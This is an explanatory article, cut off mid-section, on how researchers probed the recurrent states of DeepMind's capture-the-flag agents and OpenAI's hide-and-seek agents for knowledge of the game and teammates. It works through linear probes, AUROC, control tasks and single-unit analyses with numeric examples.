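# What capture-the-flag and hide-and-seek agents were shown to know about the game and each other

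## The two games, the two agents and the tests applied to them

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent, usually a neural network, acts in an environment and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it did. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights so that actions that brought more reward become more likely. When several agents share an environment, each agent's success depends on what the others do, so keeping track of teammates and opponents would give it an advantage. How much does an agent learn about the other players from reward alone?

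Two studies from the late 2010s are relevant to what agents knew about their game and each other, though neither made this its main subject. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents to play capture the flag, then tested which facts about the game, including facts about a teammate, could be read from the network's internal state. *Science* published the work in May 2019, according to the team's plain-language account, *Capture the Flag* (2019). In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek, then measured how well they did on five new tasks. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) covers the capture-the-flag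 agent alongside later work on Minecraft and other games.

### Capture the flag

DeepMind used the version of capture the flag in Quake III Arena, a first-person shooter from 1999, toning down the visual violence but keeping the mechanics. Two teams each have a base with a flag. A player picks up the opponents' flag by touching it, carries it home, and scores a capture by touching their own flag, which must be at its base.

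Players can also tag opponents with a disc gadget. A tagged player reappears, or respawns, at their own base after a delay. If they were carrying a flag, it drops and becomes stray. Players from the team that owns the flag can touch it to return it to base at once, and players from the other team can touch it to pick it up and continue the capture attempt. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

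These rules make a teammate's situation matter. Suppose each team holds the other's flag. Neither carrier can score, and the deadlock lasts until somebody tags a carrier. A player whose teammate has the opponents' flag gains nothing by heading for the opponents' base to fetch it, and may gain a lot by getting their own flag back. (This follows from the rules; Jaderberg and colleagues do not argue it.)

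Agents trained in two-against-two games, on maps that changed from game to game. The indoor maps were randomly generated mazes of rooms and corridors, half of them 13 by 13 cells and half 17 by 17. The outdoor maps came from a stock of 1,000 hilly landscapes with rocks and cacti. An agent therefore could not simply memorise where the flags stood. It could not count on a familiar partner either, because 30 agents trained as a population. Teammates and opponents were drawn from that population, with a preference for players of similar skill. Players could not communicate outside the game.

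DeepMind's agent, FTW ("For The Win"), receives a colour image of 84 by 84 pixels from its own first-person viewpoint, including the on-screen game information, 15 times a second. A five-minute game therefore lasts 4,500 steps. At each step the agent selects one of 540 combinations of turning, looking up or down, moving, sidestepping, jumping and tagging. It gets no map or list of players, so it sees a teammate only as pixels, and only when the teammate is in view.

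A single win or loss after thousands of actions gives the learning algorithm little information about which actions helped. Each FTW agent therefore also had an internal reward, made up of its own learned values for 13 game events, such as picking up a flag. Population-level training adjusted those values to improve the agent's chances of winning.

### Hide-and-seek

OpenAI's game takes place in a physics simulator. One to three hiders try to stay out of the line of sight of one to three seekers. The play area contains randomly placed walls and rooms, three to nine movable boxes and two movable ramps. Agents can grab and drag objects or lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

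An episode lasts 240 time steps. During the first 40% (96 steps), the seekers cannot move and nobody earns any reward, so the hiders have time to run away or move objects around. After that, hiders receive +1 while all of them are hidden and −1 when a seeker sees any of them, and seekers receive the opposite. Teammates share the same reward, so a well-hidden hider still gets −1 if a seeker sees its teammate. Agents also receive a penalty of 10 for straying too far outside the play area. They are not directly rewarded for using boxes or ramps, but after about 25 million episodes hiders began to build shelters from boxes, and after another 75 million seekers began to use ramps to get in over the top.

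A hide-and-seek agent receives the positions and velocities of objects and other agents as numbers rather than pixels, along with the sizes of boxes, each agent's team and the time left in the preparation phase. It gets no information about anything that is behind a wall or outside a 135-degree cone in front of it, because the network masks those entries. Thirty sensors around the agent's body measure distance, somewhat like lidar, the laser rangefinder on some self-driving cars.

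This difference in input means that similar findings about "knowledge" would not be equally informative in the two games. An FTW agent has to detect its teammate in an image before it can keep any record of it. A hide-and-seek agent receives the exact position of a visible teammate as input, so finding that position inside the network a moment later would show little. In hide-and-seek, it would be more informative to test what the network represents about an agent that has gone out of view.

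### Why memory helps, and where each network keeps it

In neither game does an agent receive the full state of play. A player looking down an empty corridor in capture the flag may receive the same image whether the teammate is round the next corner or at the far end of the map. Jaderberg and colleagues express the consequence in the standard mathematics of partial observation. If the agent had access to the whole state *s*, its best action would depend on *s* alone. Since it does not, the action has to depend on the history of observations *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ, and the value of the present moment is an average over all the states that might lie behind that history:

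*V*ₜ = Σₛ P(*s* | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ) · E[*R*ₜ | *s*]

Here *R*ₜ is the sum of future rewards, with distant ones discounted, and P is the probability of each state given everything observed so far. A network without memory can use only *xₜ*, but one that has stored information about the teammate turning left three seconds ago can rule out many states that are consistent with the current image.

Training will not necessarily fill the memory with facts about other players. *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that information about a teammate may not directly affect an agent's own reward, in which case reinforcement learning alone may not retain it. The paper proposes also training agents to predict their teammates' future motion and rewards. The FTW agent's training included two side tasks, controlling changes in the pixels and predicting upcoming reward,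 but the agent was not trained to predict or report anything about its teammate.

Both agents carry information forward in LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a common kind of recurrent network. At each step, a recurrent network combines its new input with numbers left over from the previous step. These numbers, called its recurrent state, serve as its short-term memory.

The FTW agent has two such cores. A convolutional network first condenses the picture. The fast core then updates at every step, using the condensed picture, the previous action and reward, its own previous state and the state of the slow core. The slow core takes its input from the fast core and updates only once every τ steps. Training tunes τ between roughly 5 and 20, which at 15 steps a second is about a third of a second to a little over a second.

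The slow core in effect forecasts an internal variable from which the agent derives its actions. The fast core produces its own version of that variable using new observations, and the training objective penalizes the distance between the two versions. Training therefore favors departing from the forecast only where the benefit of using the new observations outweighs the penalty.

The FTW agent's slow core updates about once a second within a match, and nothing in its design reserves it for facts about any player, so "slow" does not imply a long-term record of other players. The design in *Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* (2026) comes closer to such a record. Its fast memory resets at the start of each match, while its slow memory updates only between matches and persists over a series of five.

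The FTW agent also has an external memory module that it can write to and read from. Jaderberg and colleagues tested the agent's knowledge using the recurrent state of its two cores. Judging from the published definitions, the test would have missed a fact stored only in the external module at that moment, though the paper does not make this point.

The hide-and-seek network takes in data about the agent itself, the other agents, the boxes and the ramps. It converts the data for each entity into a vector and passes the vectors through an attention layer, which lets the representation of each entity draw on the others. The network then averages the results, joins the average to the agent's data about itself, and feeds this into a 256-unit LSTM whose output determines the agent's actions. All agents share the same weights, but each has its own observations and recurrent state.

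Masking happens before the LSTM, so any information the network has about a hidden seeker's location must come from earlier observations, the range sensors or the visible parts of the scene. This follows from the architecture, though Baker and colleagues do not say it. A separate network, the critic, receives all the information, including information about hidden agents, but it is used only during training, to estimate future reward.

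### Reading a fact from the recurrent state

A linear probe is a simple classifier that an experimenter trains to predict some fact about the game from a network's internal state, without changing the network. To build one for "my teammate holds the flag", the experimenter records the agent's recurrent state at many moments and gets the true answer for each from the game engine. The probe multiplies each number in the state by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Training the probe means finding the weights that make its scores best match the true answers.

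In a toy example, a probe predicts whether a teammate has the flag from a recurrent state of just two numbers, using fitted weights of 4 and −1 and a constant of −2. A moment with state (0.9, 0.2) gets a total of 3.6 − 0.2 − 2 = 1.4, which becomes a score of 0.80. A moment with state (0.3, 0.6) gets −1.4, or 0.20. The probe therefore predicts that the teammate has the flag at the first moment but not at the second. Jaderberg and colleagues fitted probes of this kind for 200 yes-or-no questions about the game and tested them on games not used in the fitting. Keeping whole games apart matters because neighbouring moments in one game are nearly identical, so a probe could otherwise score well by matching near-copies of moments used in the fitting.

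The probe is restricted to a weighted sum because a more powerful classifier might work out the fact from raw information in the state, and its success would then reflect the classifier as much as the agent. There is also a theoretical reason to expect weighted sums to work. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) starts from an ideal observer who keeps a list of probabilities, one for each possible state of the game. The chance of any next observation is a weighted sum of that list, so a linear probe can recover such predictions if a network holds the list in its activations. The conclusion depends heavily on that condition, and the argument concerns language models trained to predict the next token, not agents trained by reward.

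Training an agent to play a game does not guarantee that a probe can read hidden facts about the opponent from the agent's internal states. *SkyNet* (2026) describes linear probes that used the internal states of agents for a game with face-down cards to predict the total of the opponent's hidden cards. For the baseline agent, R², the share of the variation that the predictions account for, did not rise above zero, so the probe did no better than always guessing the average. R² reached 0.168 in only one of the three representations examined, which came from an agent with additional training targets.

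A fact is decodable if a probe can predict it from the agent's internal state better than chance. Jaderberg and colleagues say the agent "has knowledge" of a fact if the probe predicts it accurately. This definition is usable but weaker than the everyday meaning of knowledge, since the information may be in the state without affecting any action. To find out whether the agent uses the information, an experimenter would need to change the relevant part of the state while the network runs and see whether the behaviour changes.

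### Scoring a probe: AUROC

Many facts about the game are rarely true, so accuracy is a poor measure of a probe. If a teammate holds the flag in 5 moments out of 100, a probe that always predicts "no" is right 95% of the time but misses every moment when the teammate has the flag. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, which they abbreviate AUCROC). This is the probability that the probe scores a random moment when the fact is true higher than a random moment when it is false.

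Five moments, ranked by a probe's score, are enough to show the calculation:

| Moment | Score | Teammate holds the flag? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | yes |
| B | 0.7 | yes |
| C | 0.6 | no |
| D | 0.4 | yes |
| E | 0.2 | no |

Three "yes" moments and two "no" moments make six pairs. The probe correctly ranks A and B above both C and E, and D above E, but wrongly ranks D below C. It gets five of the six pairs right, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. If C and D had received the same score, the pair would have counted as half, under the counting rule in *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data*. Random scores give 50% on average, and a perfect ranking gives 100%. The probe that always predicts "no" ties every pair, so it scores 50%.

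### Looking for a single unit

A probe may use every number in the recurrent state, but Jaderberg and colleagues also tested whether a single number, or unit, could predict a fact about the game. They recorded 100 games and, for a given fact, had an algorithm search for the unit and threshold that best separated the moments when the fact was true from those when it was false. If that comparison was right at more than 97% of the 450,000 recorded steps, they called the unit distinctly selective (here, a "selective unit"). In a made-up example, unit 12 might stay near 0.8 whenever the teammate holds the flag and near 0.1 otherwise, so the rule "above 0.5 means yes" would almost never fail.

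The 97% threshold is for ordinary accuracy, which, unlike AUROC, depends on how often the fact holds. If a fact is false at 98% of steps, a rule that always predicts "no" would be 98% accurate and pass.

### Giving a trained agent something new to do

Baker and colleagues instead used transfer tasks, which are new tasks given to an already trained agent to see what its earlier training contributes. In one, the agent must find a box, lock it and return to where it started. If an agent trained on hide-and-seek masters this sooner than an identical network that starts from random weights, something in the earlier training helped, perhaps a better memory for places. The researchers also made a comparison with count-based pretraining, in which an agent earns reward for reaching states it has rarely visited. This helps separate what hide-and-seek teaches from what an agent might learn by exploring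 the same kind of environment.

OpenAI explained that reward would not measure progress in hide-and-seek, because it can stay flat whether both teams are improving at the same rate or have both stopped improving.

In most of the tasks, the researchers reset the agent's final layer and then fine-tuned the whole network, meaning they trained it further on the new task. In one task, they froze the network's weights and trained only a new output layer to predict, from the recurrent state, how many boxes had moved out of sight to one side. This frozen test is similar to the probe, since both measure what can be read from a state that no longer changes with training. Fine-tuning gives less specific evidence. A faster learning curve shows that something carried over, but the curve alone does not show whether it was a memory, a way of processing the input or a habit of movement.

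### Four things to know about another player

"Knowledge of other agents" can mean knowledge of their status, position, intentions or beliefs. These are worth separating because evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence of another. Neither research team sorted its results into these categories, which do not come from an established taxonomy.

Status is the condition another player is in, such as whether a teammate is carrying the flag or a seeker is holding a ramp. Position is where that player is, even when out of view. The game engine records both, so an experimenter can train a probe directly on the true values.

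Intention is what another player is trying to do, such as a teammate trying to reach the opponents' base or a seeker trying to use a ramp to climb into a fort. The game engine doesn't record intentions, so the closest substitute is usually what the player does next. This substitute is imperfect because a teammate may set out for the flag and be stopped by the first opponent it meets. An agent may also predict another player's movements from speed and direction alone, without knowing what that player intends.

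Another player's belief is what that player takes to be true, and it may be false. Suppose a seeker sees a hider go behind the left-hand wall, and the hider then crosses to the right unseen. Based on what it saw, the seeker would still place the hider on the left. A teammate that represents the seeker's belief would expect it to search there, but so would one that has only learned that seekers go where they last saw someone. Distinguishing the two requires a test designed for that purpose.

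The technical literature often uses "belief" in a simpler sense. In *Communications-free Collective Intelligence Via Allocentric Belief* (2026), one agent's belief about another is an estimate of that agent's state, scored against its true state. That would count as knowledge of status or position in the division above. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) comes closer to the fourth sense, because its method tries to influence the opponent's own beliefs.

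## Capture the flag: 200 yes-or-no questions about the game

By the end of training, FTW agents won more often than strong human players, and Jaderberg and colleagues suspected that agents this good had learned a rich internal representation of the game. To check, they fitted linear probes to the agents' recurrent state, one for each of 200 yes-or-no questions that the game engine could answer. The results below come from the 2018 preprint. *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) is the later journal version.

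### Forty questions at five moments

The 200 questions are really 40 questions, each asked about five moments that run from 20 frames before the recorded state to 20 frames after it. The paper's examples ask whether the agent has the flag, whether it saw its teammate recently and whether it will soon be in the opponents' base. These look like present, past and future versions of simple facts. If so, the teammate question amounts to "was my teammate in view?", asked about a slightly earlier moment. (That is an inference from the wording and the time offsets.)

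The agent acts 15 times a second, so the furthest offset, 20 frames, is 1.3 seconds if each frame is one agent step. The game runs four times as fast, because it repeats each of the agent's actions four times, so 20 game frames would last only a third of a second. The past that Jaderberg and colleagues call "distant" is therefore little more than a second ago at most. A teammate can easily be out of sight for much longer, and these offsets do not test whether the agent keeps track of it in the meantime.

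The question "Did I see my teammate recently?" is also coarse. A player's field of view is 90 degrees wide, so a "yes" means that the teammate was somewhere in the quarter-circle ahead of the agent a moment ago. It doesn't give the teammate's coordinates or direction of travel. Of the four kinds of knowledge in the previous section, it is closer to status than to position.

Questions of this form could at best place a teammate in a region, such as a particular room. DeepMind had finer information from the game engine, which it used in a separate analysis of behaviour: whether the teammate was in the same room as the agent, and whether the shortest path to each of the other three players was above or below a threshold. A probe trained to predict a teammate's coordinates would have tested position more directly.

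### Fitting and testing a probe

For each question, the probe takes the states of the fast and slow cores at one moment, joined into a single list of numbers *h*, and computes

*P*(yes | *h*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

Here *w* holds the probe's weights and *b* is its constant. This is logistic regression. Fitting it means choosing the *w* and *b* that minimise

*L* = −Σᵢ *c*ᵢ [*y*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ + (1 − *y*ᵢ) log(1 − *p*ᵢ)]

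where *y*ᵢ is 1 if the true answer at moment *i* is yes and 0 if it is no, and *p*ᵢ is the probe's score for that moment. A confident wrong answer adds far more to *L* than a hesitant one.

The factor *c*ᵢ makes the regression "balanced". Jaderberg and colleagues name the method without giving the factors, but in the usual version the "yes" answers and the "no" answers each get half of the total weight. If the answer is yes at 5% of moments, each "yes" gets a weight of 10 and each "no" about 0.53. Without this correction, the fit would depend mostly on the many moments when the answer is no.

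The researchers used 4.5 million game situations, the equivalent of 1,000 complete games. For three-fold cross-validation, they divided the games into three groups without splitting any game between groups. They fitted each probe on two groups and tested it on the third, repeating this until each group had served as the test set once.

Suppose a teammate carries the flag for ten seconds, which gives 150 consecutive steps with the same answer. A random split of individual steps would put about 100 of them in the fitting data and 50 in the test data, so the probe could score well by detecting anything peculiar to those ten seconds, such as the rocks the agent was passing. Putting all of a game's steps in the same set prevents this. Each indoor game also has a new map, so the probe is tested on indoor mazes that were not in its fitting data.

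Neighbouring steps are so alike that the 4.5 million steps amount to far fewer independent examples. For a rare situation, the number may be in the hundreds.

### When the agent counts as having knowledge

DeepMind's definition of knowledge requires a linear probe to decode the fact "with sufficient accuracy", but the paper sets no cutoff for the 200 probes. Without one, middling scores are the hardest to interpret. An AUROC of 70%, for example, is well above chance, but the probe still ranks three pairs in ten the wrong way round, so it is unclear whether the agent "knows" the fact.

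The definition also requires that a weighted sum be able to extract the information. Suppose one number in the state is high when the teammate is in the red base and another is high when the agent is on the red team. The teammate is at home if both numbers are high or both are low. A weighted sum cannot express that rule, though a small nonlinear network could. The later layers of the agent's own network are nonlinear and might use the information anyway, so a low score is only weak evidence that the agent lacks it. One remedy is to fit a nonlinear probe alongside the linear one, as *Refit the Probe* (2026) did for small networks trained on artificial tasks. In one set of networks, accuracy rose only from 0.961 to 0.969 in a transformer layer, and from 0.804 to 0.852 in a layer of Mamba, a recurrent design. In another set, the nonlinear probe found nothing extra.

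The word "knowledge" is least apt for questions about the future. An agent running towards the opponents' base will probably be there soon, and a probe can predict this from the agent's position and speed even if the agent hasn't represented its arrival. Correct predictions about a teammate's future could rest on similarly simple information.

### What the probes found

In the text, Jaderberg and colleagues single out the score for "both flags are stray", meaning that both have been dropped away from their bases. The probe on the FTW agent reached an AUROC of 91%, against 70% for a baseline agent. They give this as an example of how the FTW agent's state encoded features related to the past particularly well.

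If both flags are lying on the ground, no player is carrying one, including the agent's teammate. This follows from the rules, though the paper does not draw the inference, and it doesn't distinguish the teammate from any other player. The game also displays flag status on the screen, which is relevant to where the agent got the information, the subject of a later section.

Any of four differences between the baseline and FTW agents might account for the 21-point gap. The baseline agent trained against copies of itself, used Quake's standard points as its reward, and had a single recurrent core. The FTW agent differed in all three respects and also had an external memory. The paper includes intermediate agents that would help separate the effects of these differences, such as an FTW agent without the two-speed memory, but the chart of probe scores covers only the baseline and FTW agents at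 different stages of training.

The paper does not discuss two further complications. The probe on the FTW agent can use two recurrent states instead of one. Stronger agents also produce different games, so if the researchers recorded each agent in its own games, the two probes were applied to different mixtures of situations.

Both agents had the same two side tasks, pixel control and reward prediction, so the presence of those tasks does not explain the gap. The side tasks do qualify Jaderberg and colleagues' broader claim that these concepts emerged "purely through RL-based training". Nobody trained the agent to report where the flags were, but both the side tasks and the reward shaped its internal state.

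### The order in which facts became decodable

The researchers repeated the analysis at several points in a training run of about 450,000 games. Facts about the agent's own base became decodable first, then facts about the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and later facts about tagging and the teammate's situation. The text doesn't give a score for the teammate's situation.

Jaderberg and colleagues describe the early facts as "immediately useful", which makes sense because an agent must find its own base to score but can score while ignoring its teammate. The internal rewards changed in a similar order. Early in training, the agent put a large weight on picking up the opponents' flag. Later that weight fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for the opponents capturing the flag doubled. This similarity suggests a link between the rewards and the decodable facts,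 but the paper does not test whether one caused the other.

Knowledge about the teammate may have appeared late for more ordinary reasons. Bases are easy to recognise in an image because they do not move and, on indoor maps, have coloured walls, whereas a teammate is a small moving figure that is often out of sight. The teammates were also learning, and early on they rarely did anything with a flag, so the agent had few chances to learn what a flag-carrying teammate looks like and the probe had few positive examples. An experimenter could separate changes in the agent from changes in its games by feeding the same recorded games to every saved version of the network and fitting the probes on those.

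The paper also plots a single curve for the percentage of game knowledge that is linearly decodable, which is a rescaled AUROC averaged over all 200 questions. The rescaling probably sets chance at 0 and a perfect ranking at 100, so a score of 91% would become 82 and one of 70% would become 40. The average is a reasonable measure of overall progress but a poor guide to knowledge of teammates, because it could rise for a long time through improvement on questions about bases and flags alone.

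Like DeepMind's study, *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) tracks game knowledge over training. Its subjects are OpenAI Five, the agents that played the team game Dota 2 against the world champions, OG, in April 2019. The paper also describes a way to learn a model that identifies plans and subgoals from the agents' hidden states, and reports evidence of planning towards subgoals minutes before the agents carried them out. This horizon is far longer than DeepMind's 20 frames, which leaves more room for an alternative explanation, because the state of a game can make an event likely whether or not any agent is planning it.

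### A map of the agent's internal states

The researchers also examined the recurrent state without testing for any particular fact about the game, using t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data on a flat page. For each recorded state *h*ᵢ, t-SNE assigns every other state *h*ⱼ a probability of being its neighbour, proportional to exp(−‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²), so nearby states get high probabilities and distant ones get almost none. It then gives each state a point on the page and computes similar probabilities from the distances between points, proportional to 1 / (1 + distance²). Finally, it moves the points until the two sets of probabilities match as closely as possible.

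Jaderberg and colleagues coloured each point according to the status of the flags at that moment, the type of room the agent was in and whether it was waiting to respawn. Points of the same colour formed clusters. The self-play baseline's map had much less coherent clusters, especially for flag possession.

The map avoids one weakness of probes, because the algorithm never receives the colours and so cannot have learned to produce them. But the map shows only that similar situations go with similar internal states, which can have a simple cause. On the game's indoor maps, the red base has red walls, the blue base has blue walls, corridors are yellow and the remaining rooms are grey. A network that did little more than store the main colour of the picture would therefore produce clusters by room type, though this is an inference from the description of the maps. Clusters by flag possession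 are more informative, although the on-screen display might also contribute to those.

The map reveals little about teammates. In the paper's description, the colours reflect a teammate only through flag status, for instance when it is carrying the flag. In their plain-language account, Jaderberg and colleagues say the colours also represent which teammates and opponents are visible. Neither account describes colouring the points by where an unseen teammate is. Distances between clusters don't help either, because t-SNE is designed to preserve neighbourhoods and can place unrelated clusters almost anywhere.

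### Could the probe have learned the answers by itself?

Even a linear probe is a trained model, and it may do some of the computation needed to answer the question itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that if a representation preserves all of its input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. We wouldn't say that a camera image knows whether it shows a cat just because it contains the information needed to tell.

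Their remedy is a control task, which keeps the format of the real task but replaces the answers with arbitrary ones. They worked with ELMo, a recurrent language model, and a standard exercise in which a probe has to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and used it wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might count as a verb in every sentence. ELMo has no reason to represent these labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang call the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task the probe's selectivity. (This is unrelated to the "selective units" of the next section.)

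The table gives their results for probes with default settings. "Untrained" means a recurrent network with random weights that received ELMo's basic word vectors as input. The control accuracies in the table's last two rows were calculated by subtraction.

| Network | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
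| ELMo, second layer | linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained | linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The nonlinear probe scored a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real task, and it memorised arbitrary labels almost as well as it learned real ones. This supports DeepMind's decision to use linear probes. Still, even the linear probe got 71.2% of the arbitrary labels right, so a linear probe's success can partly reflect the probe's own ability to fit labels rather than what the agent represents.

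DeepMind could not have used this method, since Hewitt and Liang published it a year after the preprint. Instead, DeepMind compared the trained agent with an untrained FTW agent with random weights and with the self-play baseline, and tested the probes on games they had not seen. The untrained agent is a useful comparison because even a random network preserves much of the information in its input. If a probe can tell from the untrained agent's activations that it is standing in a red room, that information does not depend on training. The difference between the trained and untrained agents' scores on the same question shows what training added. The comparison is imperfect because an untrained agent moves at random and so rarely gets into the situations that a good player does.

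The last two rows of the table show why an untrained baseline does not replace a control task. ELMo's second layer was only 0.3 points more accurate than the untrained network, so accuracy alone would suggest that training contributed almost nothing. But its selectivity was 10.8 points higher, and Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe on the untrained network relied much more on recognising individual words. ELMo's first layer was more accurate than its second but less selective, so a higher score does not necessarily mean a better representation of the property being probed. The same caution applies to comparing the FTW agent with its baseline. DeepMind's gap of 21 points is much larger than the 0.6 points between ELMo's layers, and memorisation seems unlikely to explain all of it, but a control task would have shown how much it did explain.

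Games have no vocabulary, so a control for capture the flag has no exact equivalent of a word with a fixed random label. *Refit the Probe* used a control that carries over more easily. It shuffled the labels between sequences but kept each sequence of labels intact. In capture the flag, the experimenter would pair the agent's states from one game with the answers from another. Flags would still be at their bases in the opening seconds, and a carry would still last several seconds, but the answers would be unrelated to what this agent had seen. A probe that still scored above 50% would be relying on something like the time elapsed. One task in *Refit the Probe* was to track parity, which is whether a running count is odd or even. On that task, control probes were right between 49.8% and 50.2% of the time, while the real probes were right at least 99.97% of the time.

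Later researchers have disagreed about how to interpret control tasks. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that extracts information by prompting a language model. The method got 74.48% of random word labels right, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. This made it the least selective method in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, which contradicted the paper's other evidence. *Probing via Prompting* therefore questions the assumption that a representation cannot contain information about random labels, and so questions whether all success on the control task should be credited to the probe.

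*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it would take to send the correct labels to someone who already has the network's internal states. The message is short when a fact is easy to extract from those states and longer when it is hard to extract, even if the probe's final accuracy is the same. The paper claims that this avoids the careful tuning of probes that control tasks require. Despite both criticisms, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for interpreting neural networks, still presents control tasks as the baseline for judging a probe.

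### Facts that go together

Memorisation is probably less of a worry for the capture-the-flag results, because DeepMind's probes were linear and had to work on new games. Correlated facts are harder to rule out, because they are just as correlated in new games as in old ones.

A probe can get an excellent score on a question about a teammate even when the agent's state contains no information about the teammate. In an invented example, the answer to "does my teammate hold the flag?" is yes at 20 moments out of 100, and the agent's state contains only whether the opponents' flag is away from its base, not who holds it. The flag is away at all 20 of those moments and at 10 others, when the agent is carrying it or it is lying on the ground. A probe that relies on this one fact gives a high score to those 30 moments and a low score to the other 70. Each "yes" moment outranks 70 of the 80 "no"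 moments and ties with the other 10, so the AUROC is (70 + 5) / 80, or 94%.

Features are also correlated over time. If a teammate is in view now, it was probably in view a second ago, so a probe can do well on the question about the past from the present image alone. The FTW agent's good scores for past features are therefore less direct evidence of memory than they might seem.

A control task with random answers would not catch either problem, because the substitute fact is in the network and does predict the answer. It helps to hold the substitute fixed, which in the invented example means testing the probe only on the 30 moments when the opponents' flag is away from its base. The probe that relies on the flag's absence gives all 30 the same score, so its AUROC falls from 94% to 50%. A probe that used information about the teammate would still rank the 20 moments above the other 10.

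*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this logic to language models. Its probes predict whether copying an internal state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with early states than with late ones, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position in the reasoning. To rule this out, the paper trains control probes on labels shuffled only among states from the same position, then subtracts their AUROC from that of the real probes. The difference was positive for all 50 probes at the layers the paper focuses on, and averaged 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, so the probes had detected more than position.

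Jaderberg and colleagues report no comparison of this kind for their 200 questions. For questions about the teammate, the most useful comparison would vary only what the teammate was doing and keep flag status, the room and the current view the same.

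## Capture the flag: single units that signal who holds a flag

A high probe score does not show whether the network stores a fact in one unit or across many. Jaderberg and colleagues searched for selective units and found one that was active "if and only if" the agent's teammate was holding the flag. This is the paper's most specific evidence that the FTW agent kept track of another player, but "if and only if" is a stronger claim than the search could establish.

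### One unit and one threshold

The agent played the 100 games used for the search against Bot 3, the middle of five skill levels of scripted bots in Quake III Arena. These bots do not learn, but they have access to the whole game state and the map.

For each fact, the researchers fitted a decision tree of depth one to the agent's recurrent states. Such a tree applies a single test, for example whether unit 12 is above 0.5, and gives one answer on each side of the threshold. The fitting algorithm compares units and thresholds by Gini impurity, a measure of how mixed a group is. If the answer is yes at a fraction *p* of the moments in a group, its impurity is

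*G* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

Impurity is 0 when all the answers agree and highest, at 0.5, when they are evenly split. The algorithm searches for the split with the lowest average impurity, weighting each side by its number of moments.

Suppose the teammate holds the flag at four of ten moments. Before any split, the impurity is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. Two units are available:

| Unit | Above its threshold | Below its threshold | Average impurity | Accuracy |
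|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 yes, 1 no | 1 yes, 5 no | 0.32 | 80% |
| 12 | 4 yes, 1 no | 5 no | 0.16 | 90% |

For unit 12, the five moments above the threshold have an impurity of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 and the five below it have an impurity of 0, so the average is 0.16. The algorithm picks unit 12. The tree then gives the majority answer on each side, "yes" above the threshold and "no" below it.

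The tree then had to exceed 97% accuracy to pass. Jaderberg and colleagues mention separate test games for the probes but not for the trees. This probably matters little, because a tree that can choose only a unit and a threshold is unlikely to overfit 450,000 steps.

### Four units against two

The FTW agent had four highly selective units, and the self-play agent trained on Quake's standard points had two. One of the FTW agent's units signalled whether the teammate held the opponents' flag, and another signalled whether an opponent held the agent's own flag. A figure in the plain-language account by Jaderberg and colleagues also labels a unit for "agent is respawning", which concerns the agent itself. The two flag units signal only other players' status, not their positions or intentions.

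The descriptions of the opponent unit differ slightly. In the preprint, it signals that an opponent is holding the flag, while in the plain-language account it activates when the flag "is taken". Only the second description fits a flag that an opponent has dropped on the way home.

The difference between four units and two is weak evidence about the agents. The different games and the FTW agent's extra recurrent core complicate this comparison, just as they complicate comparing the agents' probe scores. The count also depends on a sharp cutoff, so a unit that is right 96.9% of the time is not counted.

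The teammate signal took time to become concentrated in one unit. After 45,000 training games, a tenth of the full run, the information was present but spread across units. For example, several units might each have been slightly more active when the teammate held the flag, with too much overlap for a threshold on any one unit to work, while a weighted sum separated the cases well. By about 200,000 games, a single unit carried the signal. A linear probe could succeed at both stages, so the change was in how the network stored the information.

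Jaderberg and colleagues call this change disentangling. They report that it was most pronounced in the FTW agent but do not explain why it happened. The agent overtook strong human players at around 180,000 games, close to when the unit appeared. This timing is at most weak evidence of a connection, since much else about the agent was changing too. The cutoff could also make a gradual improvement look sudden.

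### Testing "if and only if"

Taken literally, "if and only if" means that the unit fires whenever the teammate holds the flag and at no other time. But the 97% pass mark allows 13,500 errors in 450,000 steps, or 135 per game, which is nine seconds of a five-minute game.

Some of these errors could be harmless. If the teammate gains and loses the flag eight times in a game, the teammate's status changes 16 times. A unit that reacted about half a second late to each change would reach the limit of allowed error without making any other mistake.

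Rare events cause a more serious problem. Suppose an event is true on 2% of steps, which is 9,000 of the 450,000. A unit is high on 90% of those steps (8,100) and on 3% of the others (13,230). The table compares a rule based on this unit with a rule that ignores the agent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of "yes" steps and the share of "no" steps that a rule gets right.

| Rule | Steps right | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
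|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 441,000 | 98.0% | 50.0% |
| "Yes" when the unit is high | 435,870 | 96.9% | 93.5% |

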